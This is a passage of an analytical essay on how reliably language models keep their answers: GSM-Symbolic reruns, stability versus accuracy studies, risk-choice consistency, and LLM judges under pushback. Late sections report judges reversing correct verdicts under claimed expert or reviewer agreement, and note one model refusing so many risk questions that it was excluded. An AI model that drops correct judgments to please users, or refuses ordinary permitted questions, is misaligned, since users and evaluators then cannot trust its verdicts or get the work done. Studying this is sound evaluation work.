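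A decline can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 7 points, from 77.0% to 69.9%, but the drop was not significant because 100 original problems are too few to measure a change of that size reliably. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. The 19 declines are not independent, since all the models were tested on the same problems and many come from the same families, but they make it likely that the variants were somewhat harder for small models, whatever the reason.

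The rerun also casts doubt on some of the published scores. *GSM-Symbolic* reports the same average and spread on the variants for each of five base models as for its instruction-tuned version. Gemma-7B and its tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, yet both are listed at 25.6% on the variants. Somebody probably entered one model's results for both models in each pair. Długosz and colleagues suggest that their scores differ from the published ones mainly because the model versions changed, but that would not produce identical figures.

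In the rerun, Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so the published drop of 24 points shrank to 0.3 points. In the published results, Llama3-8B did better on the variants (74.6%) than on the originals (61.0%), but in the rerun it did worse on them (47.4%, compared with 55.0% on the originals). Ivanova and colleagues had found four significant differences, two of which were for these models.

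### The variants contained larger numbers

In one GSM8K problem, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and his aunt buys him enough bouncy balls to bring his toys to 62. The question is how many bouncy balls she bought, and the answer is 14. In one generated version, the numbers are 71, 47 and 30, with a total of 238, and the answer is 90. This version requires the same steps with harder arithmetic. Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted in the wrong direction and answered that the problem was faulty.

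Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for this problem, as printed in *GSM-Symbolic*, could not have produced the original, because it allowed only totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls. They measured how often two small models made mistakes in additions of different lengths and applied these error rates to the template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the printed ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop in its published score, although one template cannot represent all 100 templates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the ranges was less than one point.

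Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges on purpose, because conditions such as exact division rule out most combinations and a template needs enough valid ones to produce 50 problems. They checked the number of digits in the answers, reported that the range did not increase significantly, and showed that models handle numbers of that size well. On GSM8K, 98.9% of the equations that Gemma2-9B-it wrote were correct, compared with 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four steps and any error makes the answer wrong, this gap lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

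Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the problem texts. At the point where the two distributions were furthest apart, the share of numbers below a given size was 12 percentage points higher among the originals. They then gave each problem a score for the size of its numbers, the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so that a number ten times as large adds one point. The nephew problem scores 5.1 in the original and 7.4 in the generated version. Adding this score to the regression separates the effect of larger numbers from any other effect of using a variant:

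Correct ~ Variant + Number size + (1|Id)

For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra point multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in the nephew problem would roughly halve those odds. Eight models declined significantly, but controlling for number size removed the significance for four of them: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

Number size does not fully explain the decline even for those four models. The estimated effect of using a variant shrank but did not disappear. The multiplier on the odds (where 1 means no effect) rose from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 for Gemma-2B. Those estimates are too uncertain to show whether an effect remained.

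Phi-2's decline stayed significant after the correction. But when Długosz and colleagues had it write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. The decline probably came from difficulty with calculation, which the size score measures only roughly.

They also reworded the eight solved examples, which changed the results. The gap between Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the originals and the variants nearly vanished because its score on the originals fell further, from 87% to 73%, while its score on the variants fell from 79% to 73%. The model may have learned the original problems together with the usual examples, or it may simply have been sensitive to the format.

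Other work suggests that number size is only part of the explanation. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) changed the names and contexts in high-school problems but kept the numbers and answers. Accuracy still fell, by 9 to 11% for smaller models and by less for stronger ones, though the result depends on whether the rewritten problems kept their meaning.

Versions of one template can also differ in difficulty even when the variables' ranges are sensible. To find the hard ones, Mondorf and colleagues used a model's internal activity to measure how far its response was from its responses to versions it had solved. They then changed one variable at a time and kept the substitutions that increased this distance. Scores on the versions they found fell up to five times as far below the original score as scores on randomly chosen versions. Testers who report a drop must say how they chose the values, because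 scores on random versions estimate how a model does on typical problems, while scores on selected ones show how badly it can do.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The statistical objections hardly affect the most dramatic result. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when a problem contained an irrelevant clause, and Długosz and colleagues did not rerun that part. The objection to this result concerns the clauses themselves.

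Oliver's small kiwis are clearly still kiwis, but another published example is less clear. A customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. Giving food away does not change what it cost, but a reader could fairly assume that a condition introduced by "if" affects the answer.

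Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so independent testers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 had to make new ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 of the results were usable. On these, GPT-4o's score fell about as far as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labelled only 117 of the 945 irrelevant. On those 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points, which the testers could not distinguish from no change. They used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so later progress cannot explain that model's smaller drop.

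The audit's selection of clauses depended on which model judged them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, and the agreement between them was a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, but with only 117 problems, the audit could have missed a real drop of a few points.

A more serious concern is that the audit used language models to judge which clauses were fair to include in a test of other language models. The auditing model may also classify as relevant a clause that misleads the models under test, and so remove exactly the clauses needed for the test. One rejected clause said that an item had been on sale at a lower price the month before. Many people would ignore that when asked for a total at today's price. The audit therefore shows that models can answer correctly despite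 plainly irrelevant clauses, but not that all the rejected clauses were ambiguous to people.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that was plausible as a distraction but should not affect the answer. As a control, Qu and Gomes wrote neutral clauses containing the same numbers. With step-by-step reasoning, the control clauses lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 5 points, and the distracting clauses lowered it by about twice as much. So part of the drop came from the extra text or numbers, and part from the content of the distracting clauses.

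All 720 wrong answers in which the model used the number from the irrelevant clause came from 37 of the 100 templates. This suggests that particular clauses cause the errors. Those clauses may be ambiguous, or they may resemble something the model usually has to calculate.

Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the errors arise when the model chooses which operations to perform, before it does any arithmetic. When they doubled the output of 134 components that tended to work against the wrong plan, 51% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components. These findings don't settle the dispute, because a model that reasonably interpreted an ambiguous clause as relevant would also plan a different calculation.

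A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by building problems from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. The diagram then determines which information is irrelevant, so no one has to judge it from the wording. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and still found that accuracy fell as they added distractions, and fell faster on problems with more steps. Some of the distraction effect therefore seems to be real, at least in models of that time.

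### What survives of the original claim

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that new names and numbers lower scores for small open models from 2024 and earlier. The typical decline was about 5 points, and larger numbers in the problems caused part of it. Phi-2 is the only model for which the evidence is strong on its own. Small models also solve some versions of a problem and fail others. GPT-4o's scores were almost the same, at 95.0% and 94.9%.

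All 25 models gave the intended answer much less often when problems contained irrelevant clauses. Without the original problems, it is impossible to tell how much of this drop was distraction and how much was a fair reading of an unclear question. In the 2026 test, plainly irrelevant clauses made little or no difference for GPT-4o and the two Claude models. None of these results establishes that the models could not reason, because arithmetic slips, memorised problems and ambiguous clauses would each lower the scores of a model that reasons adequately.

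Mirzadeh and colleagues did check their templates. They confirmed that each one gave the right answer with the original numbers, and they read ten generated problems from each. But those problems could all be valid individually, and a shift towards larger numbers is visible only when the whole set is compared with the originals. Checking that every original value lay inside its permitted range would have caught the fault in the nephew template. Letting the models use a calculator on both sets would have shown how much of the decline was due to arithmetic.

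*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems that matched GSM8K in how often people solved them, how many steps they required and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems, which points to partial memorisation. Many of the strongest models showed little sign of it. Because the new problems were about as hard for people as the old ones, this drop is better evidence of memorisation than the drop on GSM-Symbolic.

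The corresponding check for the added clauses is to have people solve the altered problems without knowing what the test is for, and to remove any clause that changes their answers. Adding a neutral clause with the same numbers then shows how much of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from length and clutter. Publishing the models' answers to individual problems would have let others run the paired analysis immediately and notice the repeated scores. A larger test should add templates before adding versions of each one, since having only 100 original problems limited the precision of every comparison.

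## Whether more capable models are also more stable

GPT-4o scored almost the same on GSM-Symbolic's generated problems as on the originals, while small models usually lost a few points. Perhaps stability comes with capability, in which case testers will have less reason to measure it as models improve. Two research groups reached opposite conclusions about this. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes stable on a task once it has mastered it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability is a separate property, which has improved little while accuracy has risen.

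### The case that stability follows mastery

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reason that a question that is easy for a model should stay easy however it is presented. They think models have a reputation for instability because researchers mostly test stability on hard benchmarks. Their own six datasets therefore range from the very easy IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, to the very hard GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA.

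Nine open models answered 100 questions from each dataset in 24 configurations. These combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, two temperatures and three treatments of the text (no change, every space replaced with another character, or a string of random characters added at both ends). A model counted as stable on a question only if all 24 outputs matched.

On IMDB, the models were right 95 to 97% of the time and stable on 81 to 94% of the reviews. Across all 54 pairings of the nine models with the six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in stability, and each extra 10 points of accuracy went with about 10.5 more points of stability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring stability, because models will become stable as they master more tasks. They also suggest to practitioners that models are already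 dependable on the older, easier tasks that researchers have stopped studying.

### The case that reliability is separate

Rabanser and colleagues start from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Before approving a system, engineers in these fields ask not only whether it works well on average, but also whether it behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances and fails predictably.

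The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The second, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The paper describes five runs of each task, plus five paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.

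Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Their overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their choice of method varies more.

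A model that is always right is also consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. Two agents that make mistakes can have equal accuracy and still behave very differently. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, its owner can find those tasks and stop using it for them, which isn't possible when the failures change from day to day. Stable mistakes therefore have some practical value, provided that somebody has checked the results and knows where the mistakes are.

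### What each measure counts

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models they tested with a baseline in which every question is equally hard. Under that baseline, a model with 97% accuracy would be right in all 24 configurations on 48% of the questions (0.97^24). The tested models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The researchers take this gap as evidence of robustness beyond what accuracy alone would produce, but most of it could arise because some questions are harder than others, which by itself raises agreement.

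Their scoring also links accuracy and stability. A program accepted an answer only if its text matched the answer key, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. An answer in the wrong format was therefore marked wrong, and it usually also differed from the other outputs.

The figure of 92.4% mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than between models. About 87% of the variance in the published accuracy scores lies between datasets, because the datasets differ in difficulty much more than the models differ on any one of them. Accuracy and stability would therefore correlate strongly even if the more accurate models were no more stable than the others within each dataset. On BoolQ, the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was stable on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they differed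 by 6 points in accuracy and 40 in stability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report both comparisons and treat them as exceptions to a strong trend.

They also reanalysed ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and stability at the level of datasets. They print the scores of 14 models on two of its ten datasets, so models can be compared on the same task. On WikiTableQuestions, where most models score above 80%, the correlation between performance and stability is 0.98. On FinQA, where the best model scores 47%, it is −0.1. Most of this difference comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4% on FinQA and had the highest stability of all 14, at 0.63. ToRR measures stability by the gap between a question's highest and lowest scores, so a question that a model always fails counts as perfectly stable. Without Llama 3.1 8B,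 the correlation on FinQA is about 0.6.

Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency between runs also gives the top score when a model fails a task on every run. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results online, explains that an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², is much less strict than the rule Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used. If one result in 24 differs, the question loses its whole score under their rule, but only 16% under the corrected formula.

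In the tracker's main table, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest consistency between runs, 0.80. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy. Accuracy and consistency have a correlation of about 0.85 among the nine agents that succeed more than half the time, but about −0.8 among the other six. These groups are small, but the reversal is to be expected from a measure that counts repeated failure as consistency. Across all 15 agents, the correlation is a weak 0.4, which makes consistency look nearly unrelated to capability.

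Rabanser and colleagues measure stability under rewording by dividing an agent's average accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original instructions, counting anything above 1 as 1. Gains and losses on different tasks therefore cancel out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 45 right answers and gained 46 after rewording, which would give it a perfect score. The ratio is also not very informative for an agent that rarely succeeds, since rewording can hardly lower its accuracy further. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, an early and inexpensive model, scored 1.00 for rewording with an accuracy of 20.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 with an accuracy of 60.3%.

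The overall reliability score follows accuracy more closely than the debate suggests. Across the 15 agents in the tracker's table, the correlation between the two is about 0.92. Reliability looks flat because the score, which runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.026 higher for every ten additional points of accuracy. Much of the correlation comes from the part of the score that measures whether an agent's stated confidence fits its results. This part depends partly on accuracy, because confident agents that often fail do badly on it. It accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the most and least accurate agents. Consistency and robustness account for the rest, and each differs by only 0.05 between those agents.

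### Small models that may always pick the same option

The largest comparison of models on reworded questions also found that the relationship between accuracy and consistency reversed with model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models, where the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. The researchers suggest that very simple models repeat an answer regardless of wording, but add that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often.

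A constant choice of option would explain it. The six weakest models come from five families, Gemma, Falcon, Mistral, BLOOM and EuroLLM, yet their scores are almost identical:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the six weakest models |
|---|---|
| ARC-C | 22% |
| HellaSwag | 25% |
| MMLU | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | 27% |
| RACE | 22 to 23% |
| SciQ | 25 to 26% |

Random guessing would not give six models the same score of 23%. With four options and about 19,000 MMLU questions, a model that guessed would almost certainly score between 24 and 26%. Models that always chose option 1, however, would all score exactly the share of questions whose right answer is option 1, and they would be perfectly consistent. The study also found a few models that gave a single answer across all the wordings nearly 100% of the time.

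The researchers did not test this, so it remains an inference. Anyone with the answer keys could check it by counting how often each option is correct. If it is correct, about a quarter of the smaller models in the study were not responding to the questions, and they probably account for much of the negative correlation. The paraphrases could not detect these models because they kept the options in the same order, but moving the right answer to a different position would have.

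The correlation of 0.79 among larger models has the same limitation as the 92.4%, since it reflects differences between easy and hard benchmarks as well as between strong and weak models. The study also contains a small counterexample to the idea that accuracy and stability rise together. When the researchers had models reason step by step and vote over five attempts, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% among the models that could do this properly, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

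### Newer models and choices about risk

A model can also become steadier by changing how it decides. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, studied choices that have no single right answer. In the basic task, the model chooses between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 10. The researchers raised the sure amount one token at a time to find where a model switches to it from the gamble. A model that chooses only by average payoff switches between 9 and 10 tokens, at about 9.5. A cautious model switches at a lower amount.

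The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, the switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It also varied less between repeats and between ways of asking in later generations, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions.

The researchers then tested four current models with dozens of rewritten prompts. The first column of the table below gives the standard deviation of the switching point over exact repeats. The other columns show how far the switching point moved, in tokens, when the prompt changed. The two columns on wording exclude the most extreme fifth of the variants.

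| Model | Exact repeats | Rewritten prompt | Added sentence | Order of options | Sure amounts shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models. But their numbers measure variation, so a higher value means less stability, and Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by a wide margin. Some of its variation may be reasonable. One added sentence told the model that a financial adviser would review its answer, which might lead a careful person to choose differently, whereas the order of the options is no reason to change a choice.

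Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same in any wording, and follow it. In support of this, older models came closer to 9.5 when the researchers showed them all the sure amounts together or let them reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

Any fixed rule should have the same effect, and apparently does. In some realistic scenarios, the worse outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were cautious in these scenarios, with switching points well away from the one implied by the average payoff, and rewording the prompt hardly changed those points. In other scenarios where models were cautious, the text didn't settle whether to maximise a quantity or hold back, and small changes to the prompt shifted the switching point several times as far.

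Older models could do the arithmetic too. When their choices went against the average payoff, most models had still stated an expected value at least 93% of the time, and it was rarely wrong. Several older models had chosen differently because of details of the situation that newer models often ignored. Among choices that followed the average payoff, the share of replies that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal how a model reached its choice, but the choices are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI system, while Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person.

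Whether that makes GPT-5.6 better depends on what the user wants. Many people prefer to take less risk with somebody else's money. For them, a change of beneficiary is a changed-answer variant, and a model that never adjusted to it would be stable but wrong. GPT-5.6 did become more cautious when the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, and strongly cautious when it had to invest a pension fund. Its near-perfect stability on the 20-token gamble would not have predicted either result.

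The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, also breaks the trend. It refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis, although Opus 5 had refused none. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

### A pattern across models is not a pattern within one

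A correlation between accuracy and stability across models helps a user choose between models, but not decide which of one model's answers to accept. Suppose three models are right on 70%, 80% and 90% of cases, and each is stable on the same percentage of cases as it gets right. The correlation across the models is 1, but each model could still be right equally often on its stable and unstable cases. The first model would then be right on 70% of its stable cases, and a user would learn nothing about whether an answer was right from seeing the model repeat it five times. To decide which answers to accept, the user has to compare that model's accuracy on its stable and unstable cases.

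Published figures for a single model often don't show whether its stable answers are right more often than its answers overall. Llama 4 Scout was right 88% of the time on BoolQ and, according to figures from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on about 75% of the questions. Given those two figures, its stable answers could all be right, with every mistake falling on the other 25% of questions, or they could be right only 85% of the time, slightly less often than its answers overall.

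Princeton's tracker has a page for each agent. The τ-bench percentages on the pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* fit exactly three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five that the paper describes. Assuming three runs, the accuracy and consistency of each of these agents nearly determine how many tasks it always completed, sometimes completed or always failed.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Tasks with the same result in every run | Successes among those tasks | Success rate on the other tasks |
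|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 19 | 1 to 3 | 33 to 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 20 | 12 or 13 | 44 or 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 21 | 18 or 19 | 33 or 53% |

Accuracy and consistency rise together from the first row to the last, as the argument from mastery predicts. But how often a consistent result was a success depended on the agent. On tasks where GPT-5.5's results were consistent, it succeeded about nine times in ten, far more often than on tasks where its results varied. Claude 3 Haiku's consistent results were nearly always failures, and it did better on tasks where its results varied. For GPT-5.2, based on the counts, the difference in success rate between the two groups of tasks could be anywhere from zero to moderate.

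The table also shows that the consistency scores rest on little data. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 differ by only two tasks, since Haiku had mixed results on seven and GPT-5.5 on five. A user would not see these categories directly. An agent can fail the same task in three different ways, and anyone comparing the resulting bookings would notice that they disagreed. Some of Haiku's steady failures would therefore look unstable to the airline, and seeing that disagreement would be useful to it.

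### What would reconcile the two readings

When accuracy is nearly perfect, the two groups have little to disagree about. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds in 97% of its runs must have a consistency score of at least 0.90 under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, because so few failures can affect only a few tasks. At 80% accuracy, the score could be anything from 0.36 to 1. The best agents in that study succeed about 80% of the time, so they have not mastered these tasks, and their inconsistency does not contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Based on the slope that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report, a fall in accuracy from 97% to 80% would by itself lower stability by about 18 points.

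A high score on an easy task also doesn't make the remaining instability negligible. On BoolQ, the nine models averaged 92% accuracy but gave more than one answer to over a fifth of the questions. On IMDB, models with at least 95% accuracy still changed their answer on 6 to 19% of the reviews. The test is demanding, since its variants include random characters that few users would type. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also varied the temperature and ran no exact repeats, so some of the changes are run-to-run variation. Still, "suitable for deployment" is a strong conclusion to draw from these figures when each unstable answer affects somebody.

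The kind of task probably also matters. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues based their main result on datasets in which the model gives one short answer. An agent takes many steps, and a different choice early on can change later steps. If rewording altered 2% of steps independently, about a third of 20-step tasks would contain at least one altered step. Rabanser and colleagues found that most recent models handled casual rewording well on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible, but the same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. They suggest that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further away with each step. GAIA also differs from τ-bench in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

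That test would hold the task fixed and compare models of similar accuracy. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on FinQA and had nearly the same stability, 0.56 and 0.57. The two gpt-oss models were equally accurate on BoolQ, but their stability differed by 22 points. Researchers could also apply both groups' measures to one set of results, including agent tasks easy enough for the best models to complete almost every time. If those agents' results still changed more often after a rewording than after an exact repeat, mastering a task would not be enough to make a model stable under rewording.

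## Whether stable decisions survive pressure

Rewording a request gives a model no reason to change its decision, but pushback from a customer might. After the model refuses a return, the customer may insist that the model is wrong, cite an expert or argue the point. Testers imitate this pushback with stress variants, which show whether a model that keeps its decision under harmless changes also keeps it under pressure, and whether its final decision is right.

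Two detailed studies of this question tested models as judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines a judge as a language model that applies written criteria to another model's output. Developers use judges to compare models, moderate content and train new models because judges are cheaper and faster than people. Judges suit repeated testing because a verdict is usually one of a few options, so a change is easy to detect. The tester can also keep the judged text fixed and vary only what follows the first verdict. If people have labelled the same text, the tester can use their labels to check whether a change was an improvement.

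### Steady until challenged

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 prompts, each with two answers written by other models, and asked which answer was better. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or giving an argument. Every challenge favoured the answer the model had rejected. On average, the challenges flipped 49% of verdicts, and claims of expert disagreement flipped 74%.

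People had also compared the two answers for 86 of the prompts. The judges' first verdicts matched the human preference about two thirds of the time, but only 48% matched after a claim that experts disagreed. Across all three kinds of challenge, the judges changed 45% of the verdicts that matched and 54% of those that didn't, which implies that agreement with people fell from 68% to about 55%.

The judges were slightly better than random at choosing which verdicts to change. Dutta and Moharir stress that 64% of the flips moved away from the human preference, but random flips would have done so 68% of the time, because 68% of the first verdicts matched that preference. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify the fragile verdicts, since it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100.

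### Challenges that always oppose the first answer

The 49% comes from a test in which the user always argued against the judge's verdict. A judge that always adopts the user's view would flip every time, and so would one that switches whenever it is questioned. The test cannot distinguish the two, and its flip rate is higher than it would be if some users supported the verdict.

Dutta and Moharir therefore ran another test, in which they chose the answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's own choice. In this test, 19.4% of verdicts changed, a share the researchers call persuasion susceptibility. Agreement with people fell only from 63.7% to 60.5% in the worst condition.

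The judges also didn't move towards the answer that the challenge favoured, choosing it 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after a neutral request. Together with the flip rate, these figures imply that about 53 of the 116 flips went towards the favoured answer and 63 away from it. The judges changed a verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it, perhaps because they treated any such follow-up as a sign that they had made a mistake.

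Assigning the targets independently cannot explain the whole drop from 49% to 19%. Even when the challenge opposed the first verdict, the judges in this test reversed it only about 18% of the time. The two tests probably differed in some other way, so the gap between their results does not measure the bias from always opposing the first answer.

Other details of a challenge also affect whether a model changes its answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, varied whether the user named an alternative answer or merely objected. When the user named one, the share of small open models' answers that matched it rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer. The rankings of ten frontier models under these two kinds of pressure were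 almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. The exact wording can matter too, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses five wordings for each kind of pressure. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single flip rate unless the tester also reports what the challenges were.

### Nine models under increasing pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks. The tasks covered safety, toxicity, the detection of AI-written text, and hedging or refusal in answers to political questions. Each task used either a binary verdict or a rating from 1 to 5. A change in rating generally counted only if it was at least two points.

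The researchers compared each model's first verdict with its verdicts at three levels of testing:

1. They asked again without pressure, by repeating the input, adding a random string or reversing the order of two opposing arguments. Between 2 and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.
2. They made one challenge. GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%.
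3. They kept up the challenge for as many as ten turns, either with prepared messages or with another model that read the conversation and adapted its arguments.

The table shows the results of sustained pressure, averaged over the nine models.

| Kind of pressure | Task with fewest changes | Average of 14 tasks | Task with most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| Counterargument | 2% | 19% | 44% |
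| Claimed expert opinion | 4% | 22% | 47% |
| Claimed agreement of three reviewers | 19% | 44% | 71% |
| Mixture of the four | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Adaptive persuader | 62% | 73% | 91% |

*Jagged Judges* summarises these results as 25 to 71% of verdicts changed under fixed pressure and 62 to 91% against an adaptive persuader. These ranges are across tasks, not models. The 25 to 71% range matches only the results for challenges that claimed reviewers agreed, on tasks with two-way verdicts. Most other fixed challenges changed fewer verdicts. In the adaptive figures, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. A single persuader seems to have changed about 55% of two-way verdicts and 45% of ratings.

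The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. Fixed pressure changed 18 to 29% of verdicts on these items, compared with 12 to 20% on an ordinary sample from one safety dataset. The adaptive persuaders did equally well on both samples. Every challenge except mild doubt argued for the opposite verdict, so these rates measure how easily someone could overturn a verdict rather than how often ordinary conversation would.

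Of the changes caused by fixed pressure, 56 to 63% moved away from the correct label, compared with 70% under adaptive pressure. The study doesn't report accuracy before and after, but for two-way verdicts the change can be calculated from the flip rate and the share of flips that were harmful. If 43.5% of verdicts flip, as they did after claims of agreement among reviewers, and 56 to 63% of those flips are harmful, accuracy falls by 5 to 11 percentage points. For a single adaptive persuader, it would fall by about 20 points. As in Dutta and Moharir's study, we should expect most flips to be harmful when most first verdicts are right, so the harmful majority doesn't show that the models gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

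### The steadiest models were often easier to sway

Comparing the nine models can also show whether stability without pressure predicts stability under it. For each model, the table shows how often verdicts changed when the researchers added a random string to the prompt and how often they changed under sustained pressure, averaged over the six kinds.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Changed with random string | Changed under pressure |
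|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 9.9% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 8.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 7.0% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 4.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 4.1% | 41% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Off | 2.4% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Off | 5.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 6.6% | 58% |

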